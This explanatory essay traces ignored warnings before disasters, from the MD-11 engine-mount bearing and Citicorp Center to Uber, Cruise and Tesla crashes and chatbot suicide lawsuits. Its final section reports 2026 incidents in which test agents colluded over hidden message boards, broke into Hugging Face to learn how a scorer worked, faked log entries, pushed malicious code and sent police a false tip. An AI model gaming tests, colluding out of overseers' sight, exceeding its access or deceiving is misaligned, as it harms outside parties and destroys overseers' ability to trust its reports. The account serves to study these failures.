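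A quarter-inch grease groove around the inside of the race weakened the ring there. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had started at the edge of the groove around the whole circumference. They accounted for about 75% of the broken surface, and the remaining metal had snapped under the load, leaving the race in two separate rings. Lead investigator Chihoon Shin said at a May 2026 hearing that without an intact race, the load on the lugs was uneven, and they cracked too, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026).

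Each lug broke in two places. Three of the four breaks had fatigue cracks, and the fourth was caused by overload alone, so both lugs had been weakening before the last flight. The lugs failed as the nose lifted, when the pull on them was greatest. The engine and pylon swung forward and up, and passed over the fuselage.

A DC-10 had lost its left engine at the same point in take-off in Chicago on 25 May 1979. The engine tore away about three feet of the wing's front edge. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet, rolled past 90 degrees and crashed, killing 271 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB found that maintenance workers had damaged the mount by using a forklift to refit the engine, so regulators let the DC-10 fly again. But Jeff Guzzetti, the former investigator who criticised Ethiopia's report on the MAX, pointed out that American Airlines had removed that engine to inspect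 the same bearing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026), Guzzetti also said that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had called failures of the bearing's race a "safety of flight condition". If so, the company that designed the mount rated the danger correctly 45 years before the Louisville crash, and Boeing later gave the same failure a milder rating.

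### Ten broken bearings

The NTSB found records of ten earlier failures of this bearing on other MD-11s. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) dates them from 2002 to December 2022. Boeing knew about five that the FAA did not, the FAA knew about two that Boeing did not, and both knew about another two. Nobody told either of them about the last one, on a FedEx aircraft.

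In the first case, in 2002, the race had broken in half and bent the forward lug, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing told the airline to replace the bearing at once and the whole rear mount at the next major overhaul. The NTSB found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its safety review, and Boeing no longer has its analysis.

In September 2007 a repair company found another broken race, this time with a cracked lug. The aircraft had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing judged the crack too big to smooth out and again recommended replacing the mount. By then Boeing had a formal agreement with the FAA to review safety problems in aircraft already in service, and it put this case before its internal review board. The board concluded that the problem was "not a safety issue". It gave three reasons: a crack in a lug would hardly grow, one lug could hold the engine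 if the other failed, and mechanics checking the mount every 30 months would notice the damage.

The second reason depends on the lugs failing independently, as the argument for three separately written computer programs did. Suppose each lug had a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million cases. But a split race damages both lugs at once, so the calculation should have been

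P(both lugs fail) = P(race splits) × P(both lugs fail, given a split race)

If a race splits on one aircraft in ten, and both lugs then fail in one of every 100 such cases, both lugs fail on one aircraft in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but one in ten is plausible. After the crash, UPS inspected its remaining 26 MD-11s and found split races on three.

The third reason depended on damage being easy to see. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that people had expected a failed lug to be "very visible and very obvious". But the bearing sits deep inside the mount, and mechanics have to remove the engine to examine it properly. UPS did its visual inspections every 72 months, the last in October 2021. Its mechanics had greased the pylon's bearings 17 days before the crash.

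It is unclear how much the review board knew about the lug. Violette said the actual crack "did not make its way" into the review process, and the decision might have been very different if it had. Yet the board mentioned an analysis of lug cracks in its reasoning, so somebody had at least considered that a lug could crack. Scott Hirsch, the Boeing director responsible for fleet operations, could not explain why his predecessors had sent some of these failures for review and not others.

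### What the airlines were told

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove. In May 2008 it recommended the new part in a *service letter*, an optional notice that signals less urgency than a service bulletin. The letter mentioned one broken race and no damage to a lug, and it called the existing inspections "sufficient".

Three more reports reached Boeing within nine months. One involved a UPS aircraft, and another described lugs pushed 0.027 inches apart. A revised letter in February 2011 told airlines about four broken races on three aircraft, but again left out the lugs. It said the failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Airlines could keep the old bearings until they wore out, and could even replace them with others of the same design.

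UPS engineers reviewed both letters and decided to take no additional action. Speaking to investigators about the 2011 letter, a mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained the aircraft, said, "I have never heard of that until now" (Claims Journal, 2026).

The rules first required a more thorough inspection of the lugs after 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise that limit to 29,260. The change was meant to let airlines do more of their heavy maintenance at once, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026). Boeing supported the request with a fatigue-life calculation from the aircraft's original certification. But going by the dates in *Guest Post*, an AVweb article by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, five bearings had already failed, after 6,058 to 13,650 flights. Newsday reported that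 the FAA approved the change after a month without asking for more information. An FAA witness explained that the agency relies on the applicant for the data.

The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights. Under the old limit, mechanics would have had to inspect its lugs 1,143 flights before the crash, which is nearly two years at the aircraft's average pace over 34 years. Nobody knows when the lugs began to crack, so the inspection might have found nothing, but it was the check most likely to catch the damage. The extension postponed it by about 15 years.

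### UPS's defence, Boeing's defence and the missing final report

In July 2026 the NTSB published written submissions from the companies. UPS argued that it had followed every required procedure and had relied on Boeing's statement that the problem did not endanger flight. Boeing had put a new check of the bearing in its maintenance manual but had never added it to the planning document that airlines use to draw up their maintenance schedules. UPS also argued that a bearing race can break without visibly moving, in which case the new check would have missed the break.

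Boeing replied that it had assessed the bearing using the information available at the time and had recommended better inspections. It added that airlines are responsible for their own maintenance programmes. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026) sets out both companies' positions.

Boeing's argument that it relied on the information available is weak, because its own staff had dealt with a bent lug in 2002 and a cracked one in 2007. UPS has a better but incomplete defense, because it knew that a bearing had broken on one of its own aircraft, and Boeing had recommended a new design. David Springer, a senior UPS engineer, testified that the letters made the problem sound "almost benign", and that UPS would have asked very different questions if it had known about the lugs. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his claim is plausible,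 because a worn part becomes a threat to the aircraft when the lugs are damaged.

By early December 2026 the NTSB had not published its final report or determined a probable cause. In July the Associated Press expected the report late in the year or early in 2027. UPS has retired its MD-11s, but FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026, after the FAA approved a plan to replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

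### A wrong rating that later reports did not correct

On the evidence so far, this was mainly a misjudged finding. Boeing's reviewers knew that a bearing race had broken and concluded that the engine would stay on. Nobody has produced evidence that they knew of the danger and hid it, and a company trying to hide a weak bearing would be unlikely to redesign it and recommend the new one to its customers. The damage to the lugs was also an unshared finding, since the airlines did not hear of it. The rating probably explains why, because people who believe that a second lug will hold have less reason to mention a crack in the first.

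The rating influenced how almost everything afterwards was handled. Boeing added the UPS failure of 2008–2009 to its closed 2007 case instead of opening a new one. Airlines that had read the letters had little reason to treat a broken race as urgent, or to report it. The FAA received four reports over many years, and its officials testified that four were too few to reveal a trend. NTSB member Tom Chapman said all ten should have reached the FAA. Even then, an analyst might have struggled to connect them, because airlines entered the same part under different names, as AVweb's *NTSB* reported.

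The years without a crash were weak evidence for the rating. Ten bearings had broken without an aircraft losing an engine, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, the chance that a broken race would lead to the loss of an engine could still have been as high as about one in four.

### Four thousand reports a year

Companies don't seem to ignore most warnings, though the cases of the DC-10, Challenger, the MAX and the MD-11 could leave that impression. Brian Knaup of the FAA testified at the hearing that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement. About half describe potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to airworthiness directives.

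So between 1.25% and 2.5% of the reports lead to a binding order. A reviewer who dismissed every report as not needing an order would be right about at least 97.5% of them, but would occasionally be disastrously wrong. The reviewers in 2007 faced the same difficulty as the road-safety officials who received thousands of complaints about GM's cars.

A list of disasters leaves out the flaws that somebody fixed in time. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the outcome under study affects which cases enter the sample. The list can show how often disasters had earlier warnings, but not how often warnings lead to disaster, which a reviewer needs to know. Suppose that Boeing reported 2,000 potential safety issues a year for 20 years, and that ten of the 40,000 ended in fatal crashes. An inquiry into each crash would find an earlier warning on file, but only one warning in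 4,000 would have led to a crash.

Perrow's complaint that accident investigators study only the systems that failed is therefore serious. But the figures do not prove that the process works well, because nobody can count the crashes that directives prevented. The reports that led to no directive also include misjudged flaws that have not killed anyone yet. Until November 2025, the MD-11 bearing would have looked like a case that Boeing had correctly closed. Other failures never enter the system, and only two of the ten broken bearings went through Boeing's formal review. So manufacturers and regulators correct many more flaws than become famous, but nobody knows how many dangerous ones they have rated as safe.

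### Citicorp Center, 1978

Some flaws that were corrected before anyone died were as dangerous as the fatal ones. Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977, stands on four huge columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at each corner, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, had checked the steel bracing against wind blowing squarely at each face, as the building code required. In 1978 a student's question led him to examine winds that strike a corner and push on two faces at once. Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (The New Yorker, 1995).

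LeMessurier calculated that diagonal winds raised the force in some braces by 40%. That alone might have been tolerable, but he had recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them, to save money. The force on the bolts rose by 160%. The reason is that the building's weight squeezes the joints together while the wind pulls them apart, so the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight pushes back with 75, the bolts carry 25. Raise the wind's share by 40% and they carry

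140 − 75 = 65 units

which is 2.6 times as much.

He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would strike about once in 16 years if a power cut disabled the damper, a heavy moving block at the top that reduces swaying. At that rate, the chance of such a storm in 50 years is 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96%. With the damper working, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would strike once in 55 years, and the chance of one in 50 years would be about 60%.

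LeMessurier considered staying silent, then told Citicorp and the city authorities. Welders worked at night for weeks, attaching two-inch steel plates over more than 200 joints. In early September, with the work unfinished, a hurricane approached New York but turned out to sea. Citicorp described the repairs to the public as minor, and a newspaper strike kept reporters from looking further. Because LeMessurier and Citicorp concealed the danger, people who lived and worked nearby, and who might have wanted to leave, did not learn of it for 17 years.

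Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the wind loads with modern methods and found that diagonal winds were less severe than he had estimated, so the tower may not have needed the repairs. His decision was still sound given the figures he had. When a flaw is corrected before it causes a disaster, it can be hard to tell whether the repair was necessary.

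### The Boeing 787's battery, 2013

On 7 January 2013, cleaners on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston noticed smoke from a burning lithium-ion battery. Nine days later, the pilots of an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan made an emergency landing after they received a battery warning and smelled smoke. Nobody died in either incident. The FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second incident, the first time it had grounded an entire airliner type since the DC-10 in 1979.

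Boeing had considered the possibility of a short circuit inside a battery cell. In a test, engineers drove a nail into one, and it gave off smoke but did not set fire to its neighbours. Boeing estimated that a battery would produce smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. By January 2013 the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of such events was 0.01, and the chance of two or more was about

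0.01² ÷ 2 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. The estimate was almost certainly wrong, and the FAA did not need a crash to see it. Boeing had misjudged this flaw as it misjudged the MD-11's, and in its report of 2014 the NTSB criticised the company for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing.

Investigators could not establish what had caused the short circuits, so Boeing made sure that a burning cell could do little harm. It added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel box that vents smoke out of the aircraft. The 787 returned to service in April 2013. In January 2014 a cell overheated on another Japan Airlines 787, at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the box. For the MD-11, by contrast, Boeing had relied on the second lug to contain the damage and had not tested whether a broken race could weaken both lugs.

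### When a near miss is a warning

The battery fires and the MD-11's broken bearings were both near misses, but people treated the fires as warnings, while the broken bearings seemed reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have examined what makes the difference.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the story had three endings. In one, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in an unfavourable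 position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss. They judged the decisions by the result, even when the story made it plain that luck had determined it.

Other experiments in the series tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through bad weather that could wreck it. They all knew the odds of damage, but some also learned that the rover had survived similar weather before. Those participants were more willing to take the risk, even though the rover's earlier escape did not change the odds they knew.

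A second paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), which Dillon and Tinsley wrote with Matthew Cronin, shows that near misses can also make people more cautious. Its scenarios concerned hurricanes, hurricane-season cruises and deepwater drilling. People took fewer precautions when the earlier event was described as a disaster that did not happen, and more when the description drew attention to how nearly it had happened.

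People choosing between options on paper may behave differently from engineers with lives at stake, but *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, found a similar pattern in the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after learning from earlier ones, their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger. This is a statistical association, so other differences between the incidents could explain part of it. The finding also suggests a limit to schemes such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, since people have to recognise a near miss before they can report it.

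Unlike a battery fire, a split steel ring inside an engine mount does not look dangerous, particularly when the manufacturer has written that it poses no threat to the flight. John DeLeeuw, a member of the NTSB, said of the earlier bearings, "We had something here, we just didn't do anything about it," according to Air Data News. Boeing's letters had left out the bent and cracked lugs, the evidence most likely to make airlines see the bearing failures as near misses.

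## Deaths and injuries involving AI systems, 2018 to 2026: what inquiries and lawsuits uncovered

After the UPS crash, investigators could examine the broken lugs and find the fatigue cracks. When software contributes to a death, most of the evidence is in records of what the software detected and computed, and the company that made it usually holds them. What the public learns depends on whether the company hands those records over or can be forced to.

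### Elaine Herzberg and the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped with its own sensors and software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

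| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Relabelled her an unknown object, using lidar (laser ranging), and assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
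| 2.6 | 45 mph | Labelled her a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Labelled her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path; it was too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
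| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

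Uber's staff knew to expect jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but by the rule of three, even that many trips without a death would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one death in 17,000 trips.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After the delay, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the force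 of the impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Full braking from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph instead of 39. But under the second limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, so the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. The software had lost much more time in the preceding four seconds, when it failed to work out where she was going.

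The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have prevented the collision in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

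That left the operator as the backup, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to correct MCAS. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video of operators. In 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

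### The email five days earlier

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed seven executives and lawyers, warning that the cars were dangerous. *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (The Information, 2018) made the email public nine months later. Miller wrote that the backup drivers were poorly trained and that Uber seldom fired those who repeatedly made mistakes. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes Miller's claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February".

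The NTSB's summary of Uber's records lists only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may also have counted damage from manual driving, or the records may have been incomplete.

Five days is too short to conclude that the executives misjudged his warning, but Uber already had evidence of the problem with its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, although it seldom checked. The passages reporters quoted describe this weakness accurately but do not cover how the software lost track of a moving person.

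Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. It removed the delay, let braking force build up four times as fast, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and changed the software to keep an object's path history when its label changed. The software also began to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The engineers knew which case they had to solve, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other cases. But the speed of the repairs suggests that Uber could have made many of them before the crash.

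### What Cruise left out

The NTSB asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter in March, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

That order applied to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by GM, when one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars.

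The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had described the crash to officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. An engineer worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it and posted this on an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees had been told of this before Cruise met regulators that day. But the company's executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. They showed reporters a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit her.

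Cruise's staff planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to answer questions about it but not raise the subject themselves. At the meeting with NHTSA, connection problems disrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit, also came away unaware of it. That afternoon, officials from the city's transport agency, police and fire department saw the same video clearly. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it had.

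NHTSA discovered the dragging when it watched a copy of the video that Cruise sent a few hours after their meeting. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. NHTSA also required a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, drafted by a paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging, left it out. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there was nothing to update. It added the dragging only in its third report, in November, after GM pressed it to do so.

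Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them, although its interviews included second-hand accounts of an employee who was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

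Prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. The admission was part of that agreement, and no court tested it. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the dragging from that agency. It seems more likely that Cruise hoped nobody would ask than that it planned to deceive, but leaving the dragging out of the second report is hard to excuse. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA and amended four crash reports to add missing details about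 the software's role.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Uber and Cruise handed over the crucial data soon after their crashes, but the people suing Tesla over a 2019 crash in Florida had to find it themselves. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

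Discovery is of limited use when a company says it doesn't have the records. The plaintiffs wanted the data that the car's Autopilot computer had saved around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from a chip in the car. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and denied that it had hidden anything.

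The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's cameras and software had registered before the impact. They also argued that the name Autopilot misled drivers about what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible, because he had looked away and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against the company as $42.6 million compensatory and $200 million punitive. The verdict did not settle whether Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. The plaintiffs depended heavily on physical access to the car, since without the chip they would have had to rely on Tesla's statement that the data was missing.

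Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the company in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, objecting to the size of the punitive award and to what it saw as a new duty to add features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on the compensation Tesla owes, that limit would be about $128 million. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

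### Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it for months about wanting to die. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model he used, and that its monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened.

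The parents had found the conversations after he died, and their original complaint could not draw on discovery, which begins only after a lawsuit is filed. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users talking about suicide. OpenAI had published those rules, so anyone can check how the wording changed, but the motive the parents give remains an allegation.

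OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also objected that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is stronger evidence of a flaw than the parents' inferences about the company's motives, because OpenAI had no interest in exaggerating the problem. It is unclear from the post when OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem, and therefore whether this was an unknown flaw or one they had found but misjudged.

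Proving that a chatbot caused a death is harder than proving that a car did. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate, and the chatbot had no effect at all, the expected number of deaths among them would be

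800 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

Many bereaved families would therefore find troubling conversations even if ChatGPT were harmless, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much harm it does. On the same figures, a 1% increase in risk would cause 720 more deaths a year, which could go unnoticed in the totals. Researchers would need OpenAI's records, linked to what later happened to users, to tell whether ChatGPT raises the risk. A single transcript can still be strong evidence about one death if it shows the chatbot giving dangerous help.

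In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no jury examined what they had known.

More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another case from that month concerns an epilepsy death rather than a suicide. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied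 To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that many of the accusations, which are still unproven, echo the states' earlier claims against Meta. States can often demand documents before they sue, which families can't do, so these cases may bring out more internal records.

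### Who holds the evidence

Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the NTSB can take and read them itself. Most AI products have no equivalent. Even the NTSB, which could investigate Herzberg's death because it happened on a road, depended on Uber for the most important data. The Volvo's computers stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, enough to confirm the car's speed and movements. Only Uber's records contained the software's changing labels for Herzberg.

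After a death involving a chatbot, the family may have a complete transcript of the conversations, a kind of record that crash investigators often lack. The transcript shows what the chatbot told the user, but not which warnings the company's monitoring produced, what the company had found in testing before release, or whether staff had seen similar conversations. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone tries to reproduce its answers. No US safety board has authority over chatbots, so requests for the company's records come mostly from plaintiffs, prosecutors and state governments, who are trying to prove fault.

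Officials can also give up evidence without realising what it contains. On the night of the San Francisco crash, police could have impounded the Cruise car, which held the full recording. According to Quinn Emanuel, they let Cruise take the car back in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian.

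## Investigations of AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Between May and August 2026, AI agents being tested by three organisations acted against people and institutions outside the tests. An *agent* is an AI model that does long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. At OpenAI, agents broke into another company's servers. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, one tried to get malicious code into public software. At Anthropic, one sent the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody is known to have been physically harmed, so all three were near misses, although the break-in succeeded. Investigators had unusually good evidence, because the agents' logs recorded most of their actions and much of the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

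### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat.

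OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. It later asked outside researchers to study what they did instead, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

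Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. People had first thought the agents wanted to steal solutions, the motive given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but better protection for the solutions would not have removed the agents' motive to learn about the scorer.

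The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI did not spot suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It then stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a *warning shot*, a term for a limited AI failure that reveals a danger while there is still time to act.

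### What METR's team could not examine

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They read the message board and about 1,300 logs with the agents' written reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI described as a research prototype not intended for release. The company had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Except where they noted otherwise, the researchers said these cuts had not affected their conclusions.

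OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand, although agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The message boards were a misjudged finding if someone had noticed them and thought them harmless, or an unshared finding if someone had noticed them and not told the people running the test. The agreed scope also excluded the training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and whether its safeguards had been adequate.

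Some of the agents had tried to falsify the logs, a problem that flight recorders do not have. About 7% of the logs contained faked entries. The fakes that the researchers found were all small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Most logs were far too long for people to read in full, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that this was deliberate, but doubted that they would have noticed if it were.

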